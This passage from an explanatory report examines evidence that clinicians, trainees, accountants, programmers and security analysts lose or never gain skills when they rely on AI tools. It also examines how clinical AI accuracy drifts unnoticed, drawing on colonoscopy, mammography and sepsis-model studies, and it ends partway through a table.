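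This explanation does not account for the Japanese result, since those doctors were still using CADe too. There are also reasons why the Norwegian trial might have missed a real loss:

- CADe did not improve the experienced doctors' results even while they were using it. They may have paid it little attention, as many of the late-career doctors interviewed by Barkun and colleagues did, and so never come to depend on it.
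- The trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be where most of the Polish loss occurred.
- No comparison group worked without CADe throughout, so a general improvement over time could have hidden a loss.

Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies. He told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm that deskilling occurs.

### Whether exposure distorted earlier trials

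Budzyń and colleagues argue that their result also affects how we should read earlier trials of CADe, which compared aided colonoscopies with unaided ones and treated the unaided ones as ordinary care. If the same doctors performed both, regular use of CADe might have made their unaided work worse than usual. CADe would then appear to help more than it does.

For example, in their own data, the ADR in the months after CADe arrived was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of about 3 percentage points. But doctors had achieved 28.4% before CADe arrived, so 25.3% is a loss of about 3 points from that level. Either difference could be due to chance, and the second also depends on whether the patients were comparable.

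Zhou finds the argument difficult to support without examining each trial, especially whether the doctors who performed the unaided colonoscopies had also been using CADe. A study can avoid this problem by comparing hospitals with and without CADe, because doctors at hospitals without it have not become used to it.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee made this comparison in the US Veterans Health Administration (*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, 2026). They gave CADe to 42 randomly selected facilities and used 97 others as controls. The data covered 816 doctors and more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

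| | ADR before | ADR after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| Control facilities | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

Facilities with CADe improved by about 4.9 points more than those without it. Because the control facilities did not have CADe, exposure to it could not have lowered their results, so the difference is good evidence that CADe helps doctors find more adenomas. The gain was smaller than the 8.1 points in the meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Exposure may have worsened unaided results in some of those trials, which would have made CADe's benefit look larger. But the veterans' doctors also started with a high ADR and did not always use CADe, which could also explain their smaller gain.

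The study could not answer the question about deskilling, which Dominitz and colleagues call "undetermined". According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used CADe, so they could not compare the unaided ones with earlier results.

The overall ADR could mask a large loss of unaided skill. Suppose doctors used CADe in 80% of colonoscopies. If their unaided ADR had stayed at 50.7%, an aided ADR of about 56% would produce the overall 54.9%. If their unaided ADR had fallen by 6 points, as in Poland, an aided ADR of about 57.5% would produce the same overall rate. The published results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

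The veterans' health system has since decided to buy CADe for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. It will no longer have hospitals without CADe to compare against, but it could still measure unaided performance by turning CADe off on randomly chosen days and keeping a record.

### A trial that could settle the question

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. But the studies addressed somewhat different questions, and each has a weakness that could have changed its result.

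| Study | Unaided colonoscopies it compared | Unaided detection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before CADe, and on days without it afterwards | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Patients changed when screening stopped |
| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without CADe, over three years | Did not decline | Doctors may have improved with time |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before CADe, and after its removal | No significant change in experienced doctors | Did not count polyps under 5 mm |
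| Dominitz and colleagues | None, because records did not show when doctors used CADe | Unknown | Could not separate aided from unaided work |

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works under both conditions in random order. Such a trial could randomly assign doctors to two groups. For the first six months, one group would use CADe on most days but not on randomly chosen days, while the other group would not use it at all. Comparing the two groups' unaided colonoscopies from the same months would reveal any harm from exposure to CADe. A suspended screening programme or a change of season would affect both groups, so neither could create a false difference between them.

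The groups would then swap. The doctors who had been using CADe would work without it for six months, which would show whether and how quickly their results recovered. Researchers running crossover trials usually try to keep the first condition from affecting results in the second. In this trial, that lasting effect is part of what is being measured, so the main comparison should come from the first six months, before the second group has used CADe.

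To distinguish lost ability from reduced effort, the researchers would also need to record withdrawal times and test the doctors on recorded colonoscopies at the start, at the swap and at the end. A doctor who missed more adenomas in patients but did as well as before on the recordings would probably be trying less hard. The recordings cannot test how well a doctor steers the camera, so a second doctor could also examine some patients immediately afterwards and count what the first had missed.

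The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies in each group, or about 3,400 in each group for a fall half that size. The real numbers would be higher, because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results and so provide less information than the same number by different doctors.

### Accountants who lost their software

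Some evidence of lost ability comes from outside medicine. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT company with nearly 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, the company had used specialised software to track its fixed assets, such as equipment, and calculate how much value they lost each year. In 2015 it replaced this software with a general accounting system that did not automate the work. Unless the company adapted the new system, its accountants had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet.

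The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo's summary of the study. Those who spoke to the researchers also felt they were likely to make mistakes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as latent deskilling, because nobody could see the loss until the software was gone.

Reduced effort is a less convincing explanation here than in colonoscopy. The accountants had no software to rely on, and accountants can be legally responsible for errors in tax reports. But the change gave them more work, which might explain some of their difficulties.

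The evidence is thin, however. The researchers conducted 18 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked for the company that sold the software. In the first round of 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the discontinued software, and only two of them worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before they began using the software, so the study relies on people's memories of work they had done more than ten years earlier.

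The accountants had also given up much more of their task than doctors do with CADe, and had done hardly any of it by hand for years. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that earlier research on office automation found deskilling in some workplaces but not others, and suggest that the degree of automation may explain part of the difference. People may therefore lose more skill when software does the whole task than when it only gives advice, but neither this study nor the colonoscopy studies tested that directly.

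### Radiology and security

The mammography experiment on the "safety-net effect" by Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues is weak evidence that physicians detect less when they expect help from AI, although Budzyń and colleagues cite it for that claim. The participants were not physicians, and they did not miss significantly more targets when they expected help. The study also tested behaviour during a single experiment, not skill after months of using software at work.

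Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. The argument that radiologists lose skill therefore depends largely on an analogy with colonoscopy. Loss of skill would be easier to test in radiology, because a hospital can show radiologists old scans with known outcomes before it introduces AI, and comparable scans a year or two later. Every radiologist could read the same scans, so a change in patients could not affect the result.

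The security studies in the previous section did not measure skill loss either, because none of them tested the same analysts without their usual tools before and after a long period of use.

In some ways, a security analyst's work is more like the accountants' work than like performing a colonoscopy. Software can turn many records into a result, such as a verdict on an alert, and the person may never need to work out how the software reached it. An analyst who stops writing searches of login records by hand might forget how. This is only an inference from a small study of a different occupation.

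A security operations centre (SOC) that wanted to measure skill loss would have to separate the same three explanations. If its analysts took longer to investigate alerts without AI than they had two years earlier, they might have forgotten how, they might be making less effort, or the attacks might have become more complicated. The SOC could keep the difficulty constant by having analysts investigate records of staged attacks by hand before it adopts AI, and different but equally difficult ones later.

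### What clinicians fear

In the American Medical Association survey from early 2026, 88% of physicians had at least some concern about skill loss from AI. While 70% worried about current medical students and junior doctors, only 28% were concerned about losing their own skills. This share was somewhat higher among early-career doctors (35%) and primary care physicians (34%).

A survey by the health information company Wolters Kluwer found similar levels of general concern. The company's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* (2026) reports that 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. The research firm Ipsos questioned 355 clinicians and 254 patients for the survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*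 (2026).

Doctors who had used CADe seemed less worried, although they answered a different question. Of 124 doctors surveyed during the veterans' study, about a quarter worried about relying on it too much, and nearly 78% liked using it.

These surveys record opinions, and a doctor can worry about deskilling without having observed it. Few physicians worry about their own skills, but this is not strong evidence against deskilling, because doctors who always work with software have little opportunity to discover how well they would do without it. The Finnish accountants found out how well they could work without their software only after their company had removed it.

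## Skills that trainees never acquire

An experienced doctor who stops searching carefully during a colonoscopy has already learned what a flat adenoma looks like. To learn this, a trainee has to practise as well as watch, by deciding whether patches of tissue are growths, getting some decisions wrong, and finding out which ones. Computer-aided detection (CADe), which draws a box around suspected growths, can remove every part of this practice. If the box appears before the trainee has decided, the trainee doesn't have to make an attempt. If the trainee follows the box and it is right, there is no error to learn from. A laboratory may later confirm that the growth was an adenoma, but the trainee still won't know whether they would have found it alone.

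A trainee who has always used CADe can have a good adenoma detection rate (ADR) and so look competent to a supervisor. Unlike the experienced Polish doctors, the trainee has no earlier unaided rate for comparison. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes the same gap in large-scale data on how people use AI. The data show which tasks people do with AI and what they produce, but not whether they get better at doing those tasks alone. Fan claims only that existing measurements cannot show whether AI has harmed learning across the population.

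Software can also help people learn. If a trainee has examined a fold and seen nothing, a box that appears there gives immediate feedback on a miss, which a trainee without CADe might never get. The effect on learning may therefore depend on whether the trainee decides before or after seeing the advice.

### Never-skilling and mis-skilling in the clinic

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin popularised the terms never-skilling and mis-skilling in their *New England Journal of Medicine* review, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025). They accept that handing routine tasks to AI can free a learner's attention for harder ones, but they worry about learners who hand over the clinical reasoning itself.

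Suppose a medical student sees a patient with chest pain and asks a large language model (LLM) what could be causing it. The LLM lists a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta and several milder conditions, and the student orders sensible tests. The patient gets good care, but the student never had to produce the list, so they never discovered that they would have forgotten the tear in the aorta. After a few hundred such patients, the student may be able to judge a list of diagnoses but not write one, a problem known as never-skilling. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, reports that a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* calls the result "false proficiency", because the competence looks real until the student has to work without the AI.

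Mis-skilling could occur when a trainee radiologist practises with software that scores how badly pneumonia has damaged the lungs. The software can give too high a score when there is fluid around a lung. A trainee who treats the scores as correct may learn to count the fluid as pneumonia, and will then make the same mistake without the software.

Learners have difficulty catching such errors. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students gained about as much accuracy as the whole group when the AI was right, but lost twice as much, 9.6 points, when it was wrong. These results show that students accept wrong advice, but not that they remember it and repeat it later, which is what mis-skilling means.

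There is also no direct evidence of never-skilling. Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that the *Nature Medicine* article describes a risk and a research agenda, and that nobody has yet shown cause and effect in clinical trainees. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian survey of 438 students in which 80% had used AI for their studies, but cautions against treating such figures as evidence of dependence or poor reasoning.

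### Medical students and trainee doctors

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94. The students who were least accurate at first improved the most.

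Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same said it had. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. That is plausible, but the ratings add little to the fact that 26 students got worse, because a student who recognised the advice as harmful would not have followed it. The exercise also had no group that reconsidered the case without AI. It consisted of a lecture and one case, so it did not test whether students later diagnosed better or worse on their own.

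*Effect of Real-Time Computer-Aided Polyp Detection System (ENDOAID) on Adenoma Detection*, published by Lau, Ho and colleagues in 2024, reports a randomised trial of computer-aided detection (CADe) with doctors who were learning colonoscopy. The trial, ENDOAID-TRAIN, was run from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. According to the group's later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, trainees' adenoma detection rate was 13 percentage points higher with CADe. The relative increase was 58% among beginners and 36% among intermediate trainees.

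These are large benefits for the patients. But the trial compared aided with unaided colonoscopies, and did not test whether trainees who had used CADe later found more or fewer adenomas without it. Beginners gained more from CADe because it helps most where skill is lowest, but they also have the most left to learn. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, pooled randomised trials of the same comparison, so it does not show how CADe affects trainees' later unaided performance either.

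Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, came closer to testing for never-skilling. They compared the independent work of six doctors after training, some trained with CADe and some without, and concluded that training with CADe improved the quality of later colonoscopies. This is the opposite of never-skilling, if the doctors were then working without CADe. But six doctors is a very small sample, and the study was retrospective, so those who trained with CADe may have been better doctors or had better teachers.

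*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) studied eight radiology trainees at an Italian hospital, four in their first year and four in their third. The trainees scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays. They read 50 without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button and 50 with the AI's scores always displayed. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI in 70% of cases. With AI, their errors fell significantly and their agreement with one another rose from 0.665 to 0.813, where 1 is perfect agreement.

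Savardi and colleagues also examined what the trainees did when the AI was wrong. Five expert radiologists had agreed that an error of up to 2 points was acceptable. When the AI's error was slightly above that, the trainees' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When the AI was off by more than 3 points, their errors no longer grew in step with its errors. The researchers call this resilience, but the trainees were still off by about 2.8 points on average, more than the acceptable 2. They seem to have noticed the AI's large mistakes but followed its moderate ones. The X-rays may also have been hard for everyone, which the study can't rule out because no trainee read the same ones without AI.

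The Italian study has "upskilling" in its title, but it recorded what trainees did with AI and did not test them without it afterward. The Polish study recorded what doctors did without AI after they had used it. Laurah Turner, an associate dean for AI in medical education, told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that the two studies are "not really comparable" because they differ in population, design and specialty.

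### Whether AI can also teach

A few small studies have used AI to teach people and then tested them. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 trainees learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, practising with diagnostic software or working with an expert. The average score afterwards was 38 for those who studied alone, 52 for those who used the software and 54 for those taught by the expert. Each group had only about four people, so the software could be a noticeably worse teacher than the expert or a slightly better one.

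The results depend on the task and probably on the amount of practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, another review, cites an experiment in which medical students became better at recognising hip fractures after training with AI, especially those who started with low scores. A similar experiment with chest X-rays found no significant difference between students who had the AI and those who did not. Students in the chest experiment practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip experiment. The chest software was also less accurate, because it had to identify many findings instead of deciding whether a bone was broken.

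If these results hold up, never-skilling results more from how a hospital uses the software than from the software itself. Most of the Italian trainees seem to have sensed this, since they said that in practice they would prefer to see the AI's score after forming their own. That order lets trainees make their own attempt and then use the software's answer as feedback.

Feedback from an AI can still mislead trainees, because one who grows more confident when the software agrees has learned something only if the software is right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

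### Software engineers learning a new library

The best experiment on learning with AI comes from software engineering. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

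The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The exact difference is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The group without AI therefore learned more, even though four of its 26 members did not finish the second task, which everyone with AI completed. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

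The largest gap between people with and without AI was in debugging, or finding out why code does not work. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Trainee doctors depend on a similar kind of practice. Debugging is also the skill engineers need to check AI-written code.

The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them by how they had used the assistant.

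| How participants used the AI | Participants | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
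| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to understand Trio might have done well anyway.

Some participants had more than seven years' experience, so the result may apply to senior doctors learning a new technique as well as to trainees. It probably transfers better to security analysis than to colonoscopy, because analysts also read scripts and work out why a system behaved as it did, while colonoscopy depends on hand movements and visual recognition. In both fields, though, people learn under supervision over months or years, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested one short session and gave the quiz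 straight afterwards. Their study used GPT-4o, an older model that answered questions in a chat window. They expect the loss to be greater with tools that write code without much prompting, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

Trainees who are told to practise without AI may use it anyway. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI still used it. In the second, after stricter instructions, about 25% did.

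### Giving up sooner

AI may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

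| Results on the last three problems, without AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, without earlier AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, without earlier AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

In each experiment, extra skipped problems account for about half of the gap in problems solved, and extra wrong answers account for the rest. The difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment.

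The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people using an initial test taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

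In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group that never had AI. This fits the pattern among the programmers, but here too people chose how to use the AI, which weakens the comparison. Those who had access to it but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. They had no more help than the group without access, so they must have been more able or more determined to begin with, or the difference was due to chance.

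Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of persistence. Instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never work alone may not find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation. They took about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about clinicians. They measured effort and practice more than the acquisition of a new skill, because adults have already learned fractions. Participants also had nothing to lose by skipping a problem, whereas a trainee doctor cannot skip a patient. Junior security analysts are slightly more like the participants, because they can close an uninvestigated alert with one click, usually without visible consequences. But analysts are responsible for the result, and no one has run the experiment with them.

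### Junior analysts and routine alerts

Junior analysts in security operations centres have often learned their work by triaging the routine alerts that software now closes. In Security Point Break's *Balancing AI Efficiency and Human Judgment in Cybersecurity*, Dean De Beer, chief technology officer of the security company Command Zero, argues that this repetition teaches analysts what normal activity looks like and when a weak signal deserves attention. De Beer notes that outsourcing began taking this work from junior staff before AI did.

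His argument is plausible, but it is commentary without data. Routine triage was also never an ideal way to learn. Analysts who wrongly close an alert seldom find out, so they do much of their practice without feedback. Real attacks are also rare. In the invented SOC with 30,000 alerts a month, 30 of them from real attacks, a junior analyst who investigated 200 random alerts a month would meet a real attack about once every five months.

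Filtering could even improve the training. Under the strict setting in that example, the software passes on 627 alerts, 27 of them real, so the same analyst would see eight or nine real attacks a month. But these would all be attacks that the software recognises. The analyst would get no practice with the ones it wrongly closes, and might come to miss the same kinds of attack. If the software instead investigates each alert and writes the verdict, the analyst may see the same 200 alerts but no longer has to work any of them out.

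Security leaders seem to think that AI now favours people who are already skilled. *Security for AI is creating an expertise paradox*, a post by the research group 451 Alliance, reports on its Organizational Behavior 2025 survey. About 72% of respondents said senior professionals benefit most from AI, because they can recognise its mistakes and correct their instructions to it. Only 28% thought junior employees benefit most.

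The survey appears to contradict the experiments in which beginners gained most, such as ENDOAID-TRAIN and the exercise by Hayden and colleagues. Both can be right if "benefit" means different things. Beginners' results improve more when the advice is right because they started lower, while senior analysts are more likely to notice when it is wrong. But the survey recorded opinions about who benefits without measuring anyone's work, and it does not show that junior analysts are learning less.

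### Forecasts of a shortage of experts

De Beer predicts that teams that automate junior work without giving juniors another way to practise will later have too few analysts with good judgement. The 451 Alliance post asks who will check the AI once today's senior staff have gone. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the Finnish accountants, told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience, and that the same applies to accounting and law.

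These are forecasts, and the lack of a shortage so far is little evidence for or against them. If an analyst needs five years to become senior, a security operations centre that stopped training juniors in 2026 would not notice the gap until about 2031. The forecasts also depend on trainees not finding another way to learn, and on organisations still needing as many experts as they do now.

Earlier fears of this kind have proved wrong. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the worry in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics. Schools adapted by keeping the core skills and putting more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because calculators almost never get a sum wrong, whereas a doctor or analyst who uses an LLM has to recognise its errors. To do that, they may need the same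 skill they never learned because they relied on the LLM.

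## Errors that go unnoticed while the system is running

An unnoticed failure can begin with *performance drift*, a fall in accuracy after an organisation starts using a system. People who seldom check its output will probably miss any single error. A hospital or security operations centre (SOC) handles enough cases to notice a trend, but often misses it because its records depend partly on what the software told its staff.

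### How a working system becomes wrong

A model that learned from past cases works best on new cases that resemble them. COVID-19 changed hospitals' patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The researchers did not measure accuracy. More alerts may have been appropriate, because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

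The nurses noticed because the software began to raise more alerts. A drop in alerts may go unquestioned, and a change of equipment can cause one. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a score of 23 or more as a flag.

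| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Flagged by the AI | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 83.7% | 84.0% | 80.5% |

The AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers in the Philips images, compared with 7 of 74 in the Siemens images. A clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one would see far fewer false alarms and might think the software had improved. The average in the last row shows little of the problem, because the higher specificity nearly offsets the missed cancers. Lowering the threshold to 16 for Philips images raised sensitivity only to 77.1%.

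An executive at the company that makes the AI told the researchers that the AI was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference. The study was a simulation in which the AI decided alone, whereas the manufacturer intends radiologists to use it while reading the images themselves. The sensitivity on Philips images is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 48% to 81%) because they included only 35 cancers.

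Even machines of the same make may produce different images. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 British machines and found that their settings and software versions varied, though it did not test how these differences affected AI.

Changes in record-keeping can also reduce a model's accuracy. If a model uses diagnosis codes and the hospital starts to code a condition more often, the same patient may get a different score. At the Mayo Clinic, someone changed the description of a type of brain scan, and an algorithm that depended on it stopped receiving scans. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff discovered this because a weekly count of the algorithm's runs had dropped to zero. That count would not have shown whether the algorithm was misreading the scans it received. The clinic relies on people to report that kind of error, although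 for three of its 17 algorithms it can also compare the output with corrections made by staff.

A vendor's update can introduce new errors even when it improves the product overall. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial mammography product on 117,709 Norwegian examinations and looked at which cancers received the highest risk score, 10.

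| | Found at screening | Found between screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 737 | 200 |
| Scored 10 by the old version | 642 | 90 |
| Scored 10 by the new version | 689 | 89 |
| Gained a score of 10 | 58 | 23 |
| Lost a score of 10 | 11 | 24 |

The new version gave the highest score to 46 more cancers than the old version did, but it no longer gave that score to 35 cancers that had received it from the old version. A radiologist who had learned from experience which cancers the old version tended to miss would have to relearn this for the new one. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had received new software versions.

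Accuracy does not always fall in a new setting. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 visits to another health system's emergency departments. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.906 to 0.960, where 0.5 is chance. By contrast, *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but cautions that this is not an estimate of how many medical products will deteriorate. Nobody has a good estimate, partly because, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use.

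### When agreement stops measuring accuracy

Hospitals can easily record how often radiologists agree with the software. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the software flags 90 of the 100 patients with a disease and 495 healthy ones. Suppose these are one hospital's scans for a year, and the hospital then buys a new scanner. In the second year, the software flags only 60 of the 100 patients with the disease and again flags 495 healthy ones.

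The invented counts below compare two ways radiologists might use the software. Reliant radiologists look closely only at scans the software flags, so they find none of the cases it misses. Searching radiologists examine every scan and find half of those cases. Both groups reject 295 false flags a year and accept all the true ones.

| | Reliant, year 1 | Reliant, year 2 | Searching, year 1 | Searching, year 2 |
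|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the software flags | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Further cases radiologists find | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Scans on which they disagree with the software | 295 | 295 | 300 | 315 |
| Agreement | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Software's true sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Sensitivity according to hospital records | 100% | 100% | 95% | 75% |

Agreement stays at about 97% because nearly all the scans are healthy and unflagged. Even when the searching radiologists find 15 more missed cases than the year before, agreement falls only from 97.0% to 96.85%. The total number of flags falls from 585 to 555, which would hardly attract attention either.

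The last row shows the sensitivity the hospital would calculate from the cases it knows about. If radiologists rely on the software, every known case is one that the software flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% in both years. If they search every scan themselves, the estimate is still too high, but it falls from 95% to 75%, and someone may investigate. A radiologist's independent search therefore helps the patient and gives the hospital evidence about the software.

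The hospital can also notice the software's misses in other ways. Radiologists who rely on the software find 60 cases in the second year instead of 90, a fall that is unlikely to be chance if the patients are similar. A clinic that reads 1,000 scans a year would see a fall from 9 cases to 6, which could easily be chance. Some of the patients whose disease the software missed will return with symptoms, but perhaps years later or to another hospital. Larsen and colleagues could count cancers found between screenings because Norway has a registry that records them.

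Removing the radiologist altogether also removes this evidence. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals can no longer compare radiologists' reports with the AI's if the AI reports alone. It argues that reports of harm are an inadequate substitute because staff file few of them for medical devices. Independent audits could restore the comparison.

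### Records that the software has shaped

Hospitals often evaluate a prediction by waiting to see what happens to the patient. But staff act on predictions and change the outcome, so the software appears less accurate when they respond well. Suppose software correctly warns that 100 patients will deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents this in 60 of them. The hospital will then record 40 correct warnings and 60 false alarms.

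Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem with a model whose accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and positive predictive value about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon useful software.

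It might also retrain the software on the same records. The 60 patients who recovered after treatment would then count as people who were never in danger, and the new version would give similar patients lower scores. If staff stopped treating such patients promptly, more of them would deteriorate. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this effect mathematically and describes such scores as "victims of their own success".

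Staff's actions can also make software look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and the hospital identifies sepsis partly by those orders, the alert helps produce the evidence used to confirm it. In other cases, staff's actions prevent evidence of an error from being collected. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated software that advises doctors against laboratory tests when it can predict the result. If doctors skip the tests, nobody finds out which predictions were wrong, just as a security operations centre rarely learns that it wrongly closed an alert.

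Large language models (LLMs) can also pass on errors in the text they summarise. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written notes to old patient records and asked LLMs to summarise them. Tentative diagnoses that the records did not support passed into the summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them. A doctor who reads such a diagnosis in both the note and the summary may think that two independent sources agree. The notes were artificial, so the experiment does not measure how often unsupported diagnoses spread this way in hospitals. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that AI-written clinical text may also enter the training data of later models.

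### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Three years later, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the sepsis model on patients at their hospital. The model alerted staff whenever a patient's score reached 6.

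| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total hospital stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

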